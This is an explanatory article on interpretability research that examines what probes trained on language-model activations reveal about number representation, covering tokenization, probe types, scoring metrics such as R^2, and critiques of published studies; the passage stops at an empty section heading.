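# Numerical magnitude or digit identity: what a probe of a language model's activations recovers

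## How numbers enter a language model and how probes read them

A probe is a small predictor that researchers train on a neural network's activations to learn what information they carry. In work on language models, the target has often been a number. For example, the model processes a sentence containing "375", the researcher saves one of the model's vectors, and the probe tries to predict 375 from that vector. These predictions are often accurate, but it is less clear what their accuracy shows about the activations, because a number's size follows from its digits, and both follow from knowing which number it is. A probe could therefore predict the size correctly from an activation that doesn't represent size.

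Most of the evidence comes from models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters whose weights anyone can download, because a probe needs access to a model's internal vectors. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, probed seven such models but could only prompt GPT-4.1, a larger closed model from OpenAI. It is mostly unknown whether larger models encode numbers the same way.

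### From text to tokens

Before text reaches a language model, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with its ID, a position in the vocabulary list. Most tokenizers get their vocabulary from byte pair encoding. It starts from single characters, finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a large body of text, adds that pair as a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a set size.

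Some tokenizers split numbers inconsistently. GPT-3's tokenizer, for example, has a token for 710 but none for 711 (Singh and Strouse, 2024, *Tokenization counts*). According to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), GPT-2 has single tokens for 819 of the integers from 0 to 999 and splits the rest.

Later tokenizers mostly follow a rule. Llama 3 and GPT-4 have a token for every integer from 0 to 999 and cut longer numbers into groups of three digits. Llama 2 and Mistral 7B have one token per digit. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, lists the exact tokens for several models, and together with Singh and Strouse's survey his list gives the following for "375":

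| Model | Tokens for "375" |
| --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | 375 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B | 3, 7, 5 |
| Mistral 7B, Phi-3.5-mini | a space, then 3, 7, 5 |

The field has not settled on either rule. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) reports that Qwen3 still takes digits mostly one by one and Olmo 3 mainly in threes. For closed models, outsiders may have only token counts as evidence. Singh and Strouse listed Claude 2.1 under plain byte pair encoding. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) found that, for two Claude models in September 2026, the token count goes up at the first, fourth and seventh digit and so on, which fits three digits to a token. This is not proof, because the provider calls these counts estimates.

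Token IDs are close to arbitrary. In Cacioli's list, Llama 3's IDs for "10", "11", "12" and "20" are 605, 806, 717 and 508. The input therefore doesn't indicate that 12 comes after 11. If the model's vectors for these tokens reflect their numerical order, the model learned that order in training.

The same token can also stand for different magnitudes. GPT-4's tokenizer groups digits from the left, so 8302080 becomes 830, 208, 0, and the token "830" here stands for 8.3 million. When Singh and Strouse wrote the numbers with commas (8,302,080), which forces grouping from the right, GPT-3.5's accuracy on additions of seven- to nine-digit numbers rose from 75.6% to 97.8%.

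### From tokens to activations

The ID picks out one row of a large table, the token's embedding. At this point "375" in Llama 3 has the same vector in every sentence. The vector then passes through a stack of layers (32 in Mistral 7B), and each layer updates it, partly with information from other positions in the text. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation, or hidden state. In Llama 3.1 8B it is a list of 4,096 numbers, which *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) uses as the input to its probes.

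Llama 3 8B produces one activation per layer for 375, while Mistral 7B produces three, one for each digit. Researchers usually use the last one because, with causal attention, a position can draw on earlier positions but not later ones. At the "3" of "375", the later digits are not yet available, so the number could still be 3, 37 or 375. Only the activation at the "5" can draw on all three digits. In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) found that the activation at the "3" of "1234" encoded 123. *Structured but Silent* (2026) uses the final token of the whole prompt for the same reason.

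The last token can draw on the earlier digits, but it has not necessarily done so by a given layer. In Mistral 7B, the embedding of the "5" is the same whatever the other digits are, and information about them arrives over the next few layers. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, therefore leave the earliest layers out of their averages. The amount of information that reaches the last token also seems to be limited. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, studied numbers of several tokens in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. They recovered the second-to-last token from the last one with 99% accuracy, but accuracy fell quickly for numbers longer than three tokens.

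The same probe result therefore means somewhat different things under the two kinds of tokenizer. If a probe recovers 375 from the activation at the "5" token in Mistral 7B, the model must have carried information about the "3" and the "7" to that position. Llama 3 8B needs no such transfer, because 375 is a single token that identifies the number before the first layer runs.

### Regression and classification probes

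A regression probe outputs a quantity. In its linear form it multiplies each entry of the activation $h$ by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant: $\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b$. The usual way to choose the weights is ridge regression, which minimizes

$$\sum_i (y_i - w \cdot h_i - b)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

over the training examples, where $h_i$ is the activation for the $i$-th number and $y_i$ is the target. Zhu and colleagues and Yuchi and colleagues both use the base-2 logarithm of the number as the target, so for 375 the probe should output about 8.55. Their numbers run up to nine or ten digits, and on the raw scale the errors on the largest numbers would swamp everything else.

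The term with $\lambda$ penalizes large weights (Zhu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1, Yuchi and colleagues to 1). Without this penalty, least squares can in general fit any set of targets exactly when the probe has more weights than training examples, even if the correct targets are randomly shuffled. Levy and Geva, for example, train on 1,800 numbers, and a linear probe on Llama 3 8B has 4,096 weights. The penalty reduces such overfitting but does not rule it out.

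A classification probe outputs a choice among classes. With two classes the standard method is logistic regression. Yuchi and colleagues use it to predict which of two numbers in a question is larger: the probe computes $w \cdot h + b$, squashes it into a probability with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and picks the first number if the probability exceeds one half. With more classes each gets its own weights, and the probability of class $k$ is

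$$p_k = \frac{e^{w_k \cdot h + b_k}}{\sum_j e^{w_j \cdot h + b_j}}.$$

*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) trains a probe of this kind on the units digit. For 375 the right class is 5, and an answer of 4 is exactly as wrong as an answer of 0, whereas a regression probe gets credit for coming close. (Levy and Geva's circular probes, which map an activation to a point on a circle whose angle stands for a digit, sit somewhere in between.)

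### Scoring a probe

A probe has so many weights that its score on the training examples means little. Researchers therefore fit the probe on some of the examples and report its performance on the rest, called the test set. For regression probes, they mostly report three measures, which can conflict badly.

$R^2$ compares the probe's squared errors with those of a constant guess at the mean:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}.$$

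If a probe predicts 110, 190, 310 and 390 for the test numbers 100, 200, 300 and 400, its squared errors sum to 400. Always guessing the mean, 250, gives squared errors that sum to 50,000, so the probe's $R^2$ is $1 - 400/50{,}000 = 0.992$. A perfect probe scores 1, and always guessing the mean scores 0.

Correlation measures only how closely predictions and true values fit a rising straight line. If the probe had predicted 50, 100, 150 and 200 for the same four numbers, the correlation would be 1, even though every prediction would be half the true value and $R^2$ would be −0.5.

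Relative error is the size of the miss divided by the true number. Suppose a probe that predicts base-2 logarithms outputs 8.60 for 375. Its estimate is $2^{8.60}$, or about 388, so the relative error is 3.5%. Yuchi and colleagues report the median relative error. For errors of 1%, 3.5% and 40%, the median is 3.5%, which does not reflect the size of the largest miss.

A high $R^2$ is easy to overrate when the numbers cover a wide range. Zhu and colleagues' dataset has equally many entries for each length from two to ten digits. A predictor that used only the length, and output the average logarithm for that length, would give about 475 for every three-digit number. If the numbers of each length are evenly spread, its median relative error would be nearly 60%, but its $R^2$ on the log scale would be about 0.99, because almost all the variation in the logarithms comes from differences in length.

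Published probes do much better than that. On synthetic questions that mix ordinary and scientific notation, Yuchi and colleagues reach an $R^2$ above 0.998 with a median relative error of 2.3% in Mistral 7B. On numbers in scientific papers, the $R^2$ is 0.51 and the median relative error is 19.06%. But even a 2.3% error is about 9 for the number 375, which leaves the units digit undetermined.

### Why the split must be by number

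It also matters what goes into the test set. Suppose a researcher collects ten sentences for each integer from 0 to 999, runs them through Llama 3 8B, and puts eight sentences per integer into training and two into the test set. The test sentences are new but the numbers in them are not. At the embedding layer the test vector for "375" is identical to the training vector for "375", and at later layers it may still be similar. A probe with 4,096 weights has room to attach an arbitrary value to each of 1,000 token vectors. It could then score almost perfectly on the test sentences by lookup, and would do as well if someone had reassigned the values at random. (Control tasks, which use arbitrary labels on purpose, measure how much of this a probe can manage.)

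The remedy is to split the data by number, so that every occurrence of 375 is in the same set. A number that appears nowhere in the training data is called a held-out number. Levy and Geva train on 1,800 numbers and test on 200 others. Štefánik and colleagues also use different numbers in their training, validation and test sets, to measure generalization rather than memorization. The same reasoning applies to anything else a probe might memorize. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* groups its test data by problem template, so that its probe is tested on unfamiliar kinds of problem.

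Some studies are less strict. Zhu and colleagues describe an 80/10/10 split of their addition problems, apparently made problem by problem. If so, most two-digit test numbers also appeared in training, because there are only 90 two-digit numbers to fill a thousand entries. Ten-digit numbers would almost never repeat, so the effect on the overall score is probably modest.

In *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019) split their data by number, training probes on a random 80% of the integers in a range and testing them on the rest. The probes read number embeddings from earlier systems (GloVe, ELMo and BERT). On the range 0 to 999, random vectors gave a root-mean-square error of 293, about the same as always guessing the middle of the range, and GloVe's vectors gave 14. A character-level network with random, untrained weights gave 10, so success on held-out numbers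 can come from the spelling alone.

### What did the probe read?

Suppose a probe outputs 375 from Llama 3 8B's activation for the token "375". The activation might encode magnitude, meaning how large the number is regardless of how it is written. The probe would then have found a direction in activation space along which 374, 375 and 376 appear in order. The activation might instead encode the digits separately, with 3 in the hundreds place, 7 in the tens and 5 in the units. A linear probe could multiply these by 100, 10 and 1 and add the results, so the magnitude would first be computed in the probe. Or the activation might only identify the token, and the probe would have learned in training which value goes with it.

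If 375 was held out of the probe's training data, the probe can't be looking up a stored answer for it. It could still be using the digits, because the training data includes many numbers with a 3 in the hundreds place, a 7 in the tens place or a 5 in the units place.

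## What a successful number probe could have found

An activation might hold the token's identity, its digits, its magnitude or its remainders after division, and each would let different probes succeed. A real activation has thousands of entries and can hold several of these at once, but a probe result is easier to interpret if we first suppose that the activation holds only one.

### Four candidate contents

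An arbitrary label distinguishes 375 from every other number and has no further structure. For the integers from 0 to 999, the simplest example is a "one-hot" code, a list of 1,000 entries with a 1 in the entry for 375 and 0 everywhere else. A linear probe on this code has a separate weight for each number, so it can learn any value for a number it has trained on. If 375 is held out, the probe never learns a weight for it and outputs the same default as for any other unseen number.

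Digit identities can also take one-hot form, with three blocks of ten entries. The code for 375 has a 1 at "3" in the hundreds block, at "7" in the tens block and at "5" in the units block. Different numbers can share entries in this code, as 375 and 905 share the 5 in the units block. What a probe learns about the value and each digit from some numbers therefore carries over to others.

A magnitude coordinate has the form $g(x)\,d$, where $d$ is a fixed direction in activation space and $g$ is an increasing function of the number $x$, such as $x$ itself or its logarithm. If $g(x) = x$ and the activation holds nothing else, a linear probe for the value needs only two training numbers to predict all the others correctly. With such activations, a linear probe for the units digit fails even on its training numbers.

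A residue is the remainder after division, so 375 has residue 5 modulo 10 and residue 4 modulo 7. The two kinds of content overlap in the residue modulo 10, which is the units digit. But the hundreds digit is not a residue, and the residue modulo 7 depends on all three digits. If an activation held only the residue modulo 10, a probe could recover the last digit of any held-out number but almost nothing about its value, since 5 and 995 would be indistinguishable.

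If the activation held only one of these contents, linear probes would perform as follows on the integers from 0 to 999:

| Content | Value, training numbers | Value, held-out numbers | Units digit, held-out numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arbitrary label | exact | no better than a constant guess | chance |
| One-hot digits | exact | exact | exact |
| Magnitude coordinate | exact | exact | 10.9% correct at best |
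| One-hot residue modulo 10 | $R^2$ about 0.0001 | $R^2$ about 0 | exact |

Success on held-out numbers thus rules out only a purely arbitrary label. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on the token embeddings for 0 to 999 in Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each number has one embedding, so every test number was new to the probe. Their best probe recovered nearly every number in most of the models. When they shuffled the embeddings among the numbers, accuracy was 0. The real embeddings must therefore have some structure that relates one number to another, but that structure could reflect digits, magnitude or residues.

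### From prediction to representation

Zhu and colleagues set out the reasoning behind many value probes unusually explicitly. They treat the activation as a function of the number. If that function is one-to-one, an inverse exists that gives the number back, and the probe is an attempt to imitate this inverse. If the value can be extracted, they conclude, one can assume that the model encodes it. With the assumption about linearity added, the argument has four steps:

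1. A linear probe predicts the value accurately.
2. It could not do this unless the activation carried information that fixes the value.
3. A linear probe can only form a weighted sum, so the value must already lie along some direction in the activation.
4. The model therefore represents the number's magnitude.

Step 1 depends on what "accurately" means and on which numbers the researcher tested. Zhu and colleagues report very high correlations, but at every layer fewer than half of their probes' predictions fell within 1% of the true number.

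Step 2 is correct but implies very little, because any code that gives different numbers different vectors has an inverse, even if the vectors are arbitrary labels.

The argument fails at step 3, because a weighted sum is what turns digits into a value. The probe's weights define a direction, and digit codes projected onto it come out in the order 374, 375, 376, but that order comes from the weights 100, 10 and 1, which the probe learned in training. In the one-hot digit code itself, 375 is as far from 374 as from 975, since both differ from it in one digit, and 399 is farther from 400 than from 999. If such a direction counts as a representation of magnitude, then every complete one-hot digit code has one automatically. The direction also gives no reason to expect that "three hundred and seventy-five" would project to the right place on it.

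Step 4 adds a claim if "represents" implies that the model uses the magnitude. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a probe result is only correlational, and they also change activations and observe the output.

### What linear probes can do with each code

The figures in this part come from arithmetic on the integers 0 to 999, each counted once, and not from experiments on a model. Write each integer as

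$$x = 100h + 10t + u,$$

where $h$ now stands for the hundreds digit (not an activation), $t$ for the tens digit and $u$ for the units digit. Each digit takes the values 0 to 9 equally often, which gives it a variance of 8.25, and the three digits vary independently. The variance of $x$ is therefore $8.25 \times (10{,}000 + 100 + 1) = 83{,}333.25$.

**A probe can recover the exact value from a one-hot digit code.** It needs the weights 0, 100, ..., 900 for the hundreds block, 0, 10, ..., 90 for the tens block and 0, 1, ..., 9 for the units block. The weighted sum of the code is then exactly $x$. The probe can learn this from 28 numbers: 0, the numbers 1 to 9, the multiples of ten up to 90 and the multiples of a hundred up to 900. An exact fit to these determines the predictions for the other 972. For example, the prediction for 375 is the sum of the predictions for 300, 70 and 5, minus twice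 the prediction for 0. A probe can therefore score perfectly on held-out numbers when the code records only which digit is in each place and has no component that varies with size as such.

A probe that recovers only the hundreds digit $h$ can reach an $R^2$ of $10{,}000/10{,}101$, or 0.990. Its best prediction is the middle of each hundred, so it outputs 349.5 for every number from 300 to 399. Its average error is 25, and its output is within 1% of the true number for only 99 of the 1,000 integers. If the probe also recovers the tens digit, $R^2$ rises to 0.9999, even though it still recovers nothing about the units digit.

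**A magnitude coordinate gives an $R^2$ of 0.0001 for the units digit.** Suppose the activation contains $x$ and nothing else. The covariance between $x$ and $u$ is 8.25, so the best linear prediction of $u$ has

$$R^2 = \frac{8.25^2}{83{,}333.25 \times 8.25} = \frac{1}{10{,}101} \approx 0.0001.$$

As $x$ goes from 0 to 999, the predicted units digit rises only from 4.45 to 4.55, while the actual digit cycles from 0 to 9 a hundred times.

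A classification probe does hardly better, as a proof in *Convergent Evolution* shows. When the numbers lie on a line, a linear classifier with ten classes can only cut them into ten stretches and assign one digit to each. Within a stretch, every run of ten consecutive numbers contains each final digit once, so the assigned digit is right once in ten. A few extra correct answers are possible at the ends of the stretches, which brings the maximum to 109 of the 1,000 numbers, or 10.9%.

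A nonlinear probe could in principle get the digit by rounding $x$ and taking the remainder modulo 10, but this requires a very precise coordinate. If the coordinate has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, a value probe still has an $R^2$ of 0.99999, but rounding gives the right number only 38% of the time.

**One circle per digit gives an $R^2$ of about 0.63 for the value.** Suppose each digit has its own circle, so that a digit $k$ appears in the activation as $\cos(2\pi k/10)$ and $\sin(2\pi k/10)$. These are the targets of Levy and Geva's circular probes. A linear probe can only add multiples of the two coordinates to a constant, and its best fit is

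$$\hat{k} = 4.5 - \cos(2\pi k/10) - 3.08\,\sin(2\pi k/10).$$

This is a wave, whereas the digit rises steadily from 0 to 9 and then drops back to 0. The fit gives 3.5 for both 0 and 4, and 5.5 for both 5 and 9. It explains 63.5% of the digit's variance and, because the same holds for all three digits, 63.5% of the variance of $x$. It predicts 388.5 for both 0 and 444.

Levy and Geva's probes avoid this problem because they calculate an angle after the linear map, and that step is not linear. But a successful circular probe doesn't prove that the digits lie on circles. A linear map can also take a one-hot digit block to the circle, so the same probe would succeed on a one-hot code. If the value probe scores well above 0.63 on these integers, the activation holds more than three plain circles. Adding a second circle for each digit, on which the digit goes round twice as fast, would raise the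 score to 0.81.

**A probe can fit any labels if the activations have enough dimensions.** To fit $n$ training numbers exactly, a probe must solve $n$ equations in $p$ unknown weights, where $p$ is the number of entries in each activation. If $n \le p$ and no activation is a weighted sum of the others, which is the generic case, a solution exists for every choice of labels.

In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) trained a probe to predict the logarithm of a number from its activation, using 26 numbers in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Each activation had 4,096 entries, and the probe's $R^2$ was 1.0 at every layer. Cacioli attributes the perfect score to the number of dimensions rather than the quality of the encoding, and notes that it was useless for choosing a layer. He had to check the probe's direction by other means, including whether the main axis of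 variation among the 26 activations followed the logarithm of the number.

### What success rules out

A linear value probe can work on held-out numbers whether the activation contains a digit code or a magnitude coordinate, so its success doesn't rule out either one. A linear digit probe that works on held-out numbers is more informative, because it shows that the activation doesn't consist of a magnitude line alone.

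In *Convergent Evolution*, linear probes recover the units digit of the numbers 0 to 999 almost without error from the token embeddings of both Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek-V3. If the embeddings encoded only magnitude, as positions along a single line, a linear probe could have identified the units digit at most 10.9% of the time.

Bending the line into a smooth curve through several dimensions would not make the units digit much easier to predict. To predict it, a least-squares probe relies on differences between the average activations of numbers that end in 0, numbers that end in 1, and so on. Each group is spread evenly over the whole range, so on a smooth curve their averages nearly coincide. If the averages clearly differ, something in the activation repeats every ten numbers, which is by definition digit or residue content.

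These results don't rule out a magnitude coordinate. The embeddings could contain one alongside the digits, and the digit probe would do just as well. Levy and Geva concede that the model may hold several redundant representations of the same number.

To detect a magnitude coordinate in the presence of digits, a researcher needs a test that a digit code would fail. One option is to train the probe without any numbers from 700 to 799, then test it on them. If the activations contain only a one-hot digit code, the probe can't learn a weight for a 7 in the hundreds place from the training data, so it will misplace the entire block. A probe that reads a magnitude coordinate would place the block between the 600s and the 800s. However, the model's vectors for the ten digits may themselves run in order from 0 to 9, in which case the probe could pass the test by interpolating within the digit code.

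### Present, readable and used

One might object that there is no real distinction between a number's digits and its value. The digits 3, 7 and 5, in that order, determine the value 375 and can be recovered from it, so information about the digits is information about the value.

In one sense this is right. If every integer from 0 to 999 has its own activation, then the activation carries $\log_2 1000$, or about 10 bits, of information about the value and exactly as much about the digits, whatever the arrangement of the vectors. But in this sense an arbitrary label carries the value too, and so does the ID 605 that Llama 3's tokenizer assigns to "10". Nobody needs a probe to establish that. People who disagree about how models represent numbers are disagreeing about something else, and it helps to keep three claims apart:

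- Information is present if one could work out the value from the activation by some method, however complicated.
- It is linearly readable if a single set of weights gives the value for all numbers, including held-out ones.
- The model uses it if the output depends on it in the way it should depend on the value.

A representation can contain a number's value even when a linear probe can't recover it. Each integer from 0 to 1,000 has a unique combination of remainders when divided by 7, 11 and 13. For example, only 375 leaves 4, 1 and 11. One-hot codes for the three remainders therefore identify the number exactly. Yet the best linear probe for value on these codes has an $R^2$ of about 0.0003, because the numbers that share any given remainder are spread across the whole range.

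Trained networks differ in a similar way. *Convergent Evolution* compares a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, with an LSTM, an older type that processes text one token at a time. Both were trained on the same text and had a separate embedding for each number, so the last digit was present in both sets of embeddings. Linear probes recovered it from the transformer's embeddings with an accuracy 85% of the way from chance to perfect, but did no better than chance on the LSTM's.

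Whether a number can be read from a model also depends on the kind of probe. Kadlčík and colleagues tried four kinds on the same embeddings and got clearly different accuracies. A probe built on sine and cosine waves was the most accurate in every model except OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings showed little of this wave pattern. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports that, in the deeper layers during three-digit arithmetic, linear probes did poorly while other probes accurately recovered the answer the model went on to give. The model presumably relies on information about its own answer, so a failed linear probe is weak evidence that the model lacks or ignores a number.

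The reverse also occurs. Yuchi and colleagues asked models which of two numbers was larger, one in ordinary and one in scientific notation. A linear probe on Mistral 7B's activations got 96.4% of these comparisons right. The model's own answers were right 50.0% of the time, because it nearly always named the second number. The comparison was readable, but the answers made next to no use of it. (Zhu and colleagues likewise found values readable at later positions in the text where changing the activation had almost no effect on the answer.)

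The objection is stronger for a one-hot digit code, where the value is both present and linearly readable. A later layer could apply the weights 100, 10 and 1 just as the probe does. Yuchi and colleagues make the related point that the next layer's attention mechanism could learn to extract what their linear magnitude probes extract. A computation that needs only the weighted sum of the digits can work equally well whether the model stores digits or a magnitude.

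Whether the activation encodes a magnitude or separate digits matters once something disturbs it. A small error in a magnitude coordinate turns 375 into 374 or 377, while an error in the hundreds digit turns it into 275 or 475. If a researcher tries to raise the number by pushing the activation along the probe's direction, a magnitude coordinate increases. In a one-hot digit code, the same push adds a little of almost every digit, most of all a 9 in the hundreds place, and the result is not the code of any number.

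## Linear and logarithmic magnitude probes

Saying that a model encodes numbers "linearly" can mean either of two things. One is that the model has a linear readout, in which a weighted sum of the activation's entries gives the number or some function of it, such as its logarithm. The other is that the numbers are evenly spaced along a line, so that the step from 1 to 2 is as long as the step from 500 to 501. A model can have a linear readout without even spacing. If the weighted sum gives $\log_2 x$, the spacing is logarithmic, and the step from 1 to 2 is as long as the step from 500 to 1,000.

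The title of Zhu and colleagues' paper, *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, can be read to mean that models space numbers uniformly, and some later work reads it that way. AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, cite the paper for that assumption. Cacioli, in his study of Weber's law, writes that Zhu and colleagues found linear targets to work better than logarithmic ones, but their paper doesn't compare the two. Zhu and colleagues predict the base-2 logarithm in all their experiments, for numerical stability. They found that the logarithm can be read out linearly, which is how Yuchi and colleagues describe the result.

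A probe's success at predicting $\log_2 x$ doesn't establish that the model spaces numbers logarithmically. The probe's outputs are logarithmically spaced because it was trained on $\log_2 x$, and a successful probe trained on $x$ would give evenly spaced outputs. The same activations may allow both. For instance, if the activations are a one-hot code for the numbers 1 to 9, one set of weights gives each number exactly and another gives each logarithm exactly.

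### Reading the input numbers of an addition

Zhu and colleagues wrote 9,000 questions of the form "What is the sum of 123 and 456?", with 1,000 for each length from two to ten digits. The two numbers in a question always have the same length. They ran the questions through Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, which all have one token per digit. At each layer they trained one ridge probe to predict the first number from the activation at its last digit, and another to do the same for the second number. (They also probed for the model's answer, which raises different issues because the answer is not yet in the text.)

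For both input numbers, the correlation and $R^2$ were very high from the first layer on and dropped slightly in the late layers. Yet at every layer, under half of the predictions came within 1% of the true number.

Their plots for Llama 2 7B suggest why. After the first transformer block, the probe predicts nearly the same value for all numbers of the same length, so the predictions form horizontal bands. At layer 10 the predictions are close to the true values, and at layer 30 they are noisy again. Zhu and colleagues conjecture that the model first estimates a number from its length in tokens and then refines the estimate. A simpler explanation of the bands is that the model can easily work out the last digit's position in the number early on, but needs a few more layers to gather the other digits. In either case, the probe had a high $R^2$ at a layer where it recovered little more than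 the number of digits.

Zhu and colleagues also compared the linear probes with small neural networks that had one hidden layer of 256 units. The networks had no clear advantage, so the researchers conclude that the encoding is linear or nearly so. In other words, a linear readout of the logarithm seems to lose little. But a network of this size has more than a million weights when it reads Mistral 7B's activations, and the training set has 7,200 questions, so the networks may have done no better partly because they were hard to train. The comparison also doesn't show whether numbers are evenly spaced in the activations, since both kinds of probe were trained to predict the logarithm.

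### How much of the score comes from length?

A probe could get an $R^2$ of about 0.99 from length alone, assuming that every number of a given length is equally likely. Zhu and colleagues sampled from all possible pairs for lengths up to four digits. For longer numbers, they sampled "randomly" without naming the distribution. The derivation below uses the equal-likelihood assumption, and its figures are not results from the study.

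Write each number as $x = m \times 10^{L-1}$, where $L$ is the number of digits and $m$ runs from 1 up to 10. For 375, $L$ is 3 and $m$ is 3.75. Then

$$\log_{10} x = (L - 1) + \log_{10} m.$$

(The base of the logarithm makes no difference to $R^2$.) Nine equally common lengths give $L$ a variance of $(9^2 - 1)/12 = 6.667$. If $m$ is uniform between 1 and 10, the variance of $\log_{10} m$ is only 0.065. The two parts vary independently, so a predictor that knows the length and nothing else has

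$$R^2 = \frac{6.667}{6.667 + 0.065} \approx 0.990.$$

Adding the first digit leaves an average variance of about 0.0015, which raises $R^2$ to 0.9998. A linear probe can reach this $R^2$ from a code that holds only the length and a one-hot first digit, because the two contributions add.

The table also gives the median relative error, by Yuchi and colleagues' formula (the median error on the log scale, turned back into a ratio), and the share of predictions within 1%:

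| What the predictor knows | $R^2$ for the logarithm | Median relative error | Within 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 0.990 | 58% | 1% |
| Length and first digit | 0.9998 | 4.7% | 11% |
| Length and first two digits | 0.999998 | 0.4% | 84% |

$R^2$ is nearly useless here because all the differences of interest occur after the second decimal place, where a reader of a plot won't see them. The other two columns are much more informative. Zhu and colleagues' probes never got half of their predictions within 1%, so at every layer they recovered less than a perfect reading of the length and the first two digits would give. Yuchi and colleagues' median error of 2.3%, on numbers of two to nine digits, lies between the second and third rows.

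Restricting the data to one length removes the length effect, but $R^2$ remains a poor measure of how precisely a probe recovers a number. Zhu and colleagues probed the partial number at each digit of eight-digit numbers, e.g. 12 at the "2" of 12345678, so all partial numbers at a given position had the same length. As the digits accumulated, the share of predictions within 1% fell considerably, while the correlation, $R^2$ and squared error stayed stable. Within a single length, the first digit alone accounts for 97.7% of the variance in the logarithm, so a stable $R^2$ is compatible with a steady loss of the later digits.

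The probes recovered something besides length. Zhu and colleagues drew a random third number of the same length as the two in the question and trained probes to predict it. Since this number does not appear in the text, a probe can predict it only from its length. Probes for the real inputs had consistently lower errors.

Yuchi and colleagues measured precision in a more practical way, by checking whether their probes predicted a larger value for the larger of the two numbers in a question. In all seven models, accuracy fell once the numbers differed by less than a factor of two. When the difference was below about 15%, accuracy was no better than chance, which an $R^2$ of 0.998 does not show.

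For numbers that vary widely in length, the median relative error or the share of close predictions is worth reporting, but $R^2$ mostly isn't. Even these metrics don't distinguish a digit code from a slightly noisy magnitude coordinate.

### Spacing without a target

Measuring the spacing between numbers inside a model requires a method that doesn't use their values as a target. AlQuabeh and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which activations vary most.

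They chose numbers in groups around powers of ten: 1 to 20, 81 to 120, 981 to 1,020, and so on. Each prompt contained three examples of a number equated with itself, followed by a new number and an equals sign. They recorded the activation at that last equals sign and kept only cases where the model then repeated the number correctly. At each layer they projected the activations onto the first principal component, and they report results for the layer where this component explained the most variance.

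They first used a rank correlation to measure whether the projection keeps the numbers in order. They then estimated $\beta$, the factor by which the gaps between successive groups grow. The distance from 100 to 1,000 is ten times the distance from 10 to 100, so linear spacing would give $\beta = 10$. Logarithmic spacing makes the gaps equal, which gives $\beta = 1$, and a $\beta$ below 1 means stronger compression than logarithmic.

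For comparison, they repeated the analysis with partial least squares (PLS), a linear method that does use the numbers as its target. They also repeated it with strings of random letters, matched in length to the tokenized numbers.

| Model | Order, PCA | $\beta$, PCA | $\beta$, PLS | Order of letter strings, PCA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.97 | 0.83 | 2.62 | 0.45 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.96 | 1.05 | 14.87 | 0.89 |
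| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 1.14 | 2.00 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.93 | 1.33 | 1.93 | 0.57 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.94 | 0.54 | 4.65 | 0.89 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.58 | 1.15 | 0.11 |

With PCA, every $\beta$ is far below 10, so the main axis of variation is strongly compressed in all six models. With PLS, $\beta$ is higher in every model (although Mistral 7B's value has a standard deviation of 8.28). AlQuabeh and colleagues think this is because PLS selects a direction that varies with the target and so distorts the original spacing. This seems right, and it's why a supervised probe is a poor way to measure spacing.

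It is less clear that the compressed axis is an axis of magnitude. The groups lie at powers of ten, so each group has on average one digit more than the one before. A projection that contained nothing but the digit count would place them at equal intervals and give a $\beta$ of about 1, the same as logarithmic spacing. (Each group includes numbers on both sides of a change in length, such as 99 and 100, but the estimate of $\beta$ averages over the group.)

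A projection can also achieve a high order correlation without ordering nearby numbers correctly. If it sorts the numbers into the right $k$ equal-sized groups but shuffles them within each group, the rank correlation is about $1 - 1/k^2$, or 0.94 for four groups and 0.96 for five. Five of the six models score between 0.93 and 0.97, so these scores provide little evidence about whether the projection places 985 before 1,015.

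The letter strings were meant to test for length effects, and the results are mixed. In GPT-2 Large the first component orders numbers well and letter strings hardly at all, which is evidence against length as the explanation. In Mistral 7B and Pythia 2.8B the letter strings reach an order correlation of 0.89, and their spacing is also compressed ($\beta$ of 0.60 and 0.53). In Llama 3.1 8B the component orders the letter strings better than the numbers, and the order correlation for the numbers is 0.41, so their $\beta$ doesn't mean much.

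AlQuabeh and colleagues also emphasize that the first component explains 31% to 60% of the variance for numbers but only 16% to 24% for letters. But one would expect it to explain less for letters anyway, because random letter strings differ in every position, while numbers clustered around powers of ten share most of their digits.

How researchers select individual neurons also affects what they find. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) looked for neurons that respond to magnitude in 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. The best neuron's activity correlated with the predicted response at 0.68 to 0.98 on held-out data, so strong tuning to numbers is not limited to models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. When they ranked neurons by linear correlation with the number, they found only neurons whose activity rises or falls steadily. Fitting a quadratic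 curve showed that every model also had bell-shaped neurons, which are most active at some intermediate number. These were common among the 30 best-tuned neurons in the Llama, Phi and Mistral models but rare or absent among those in the Qwen models.

### Distances between pairs of numbers

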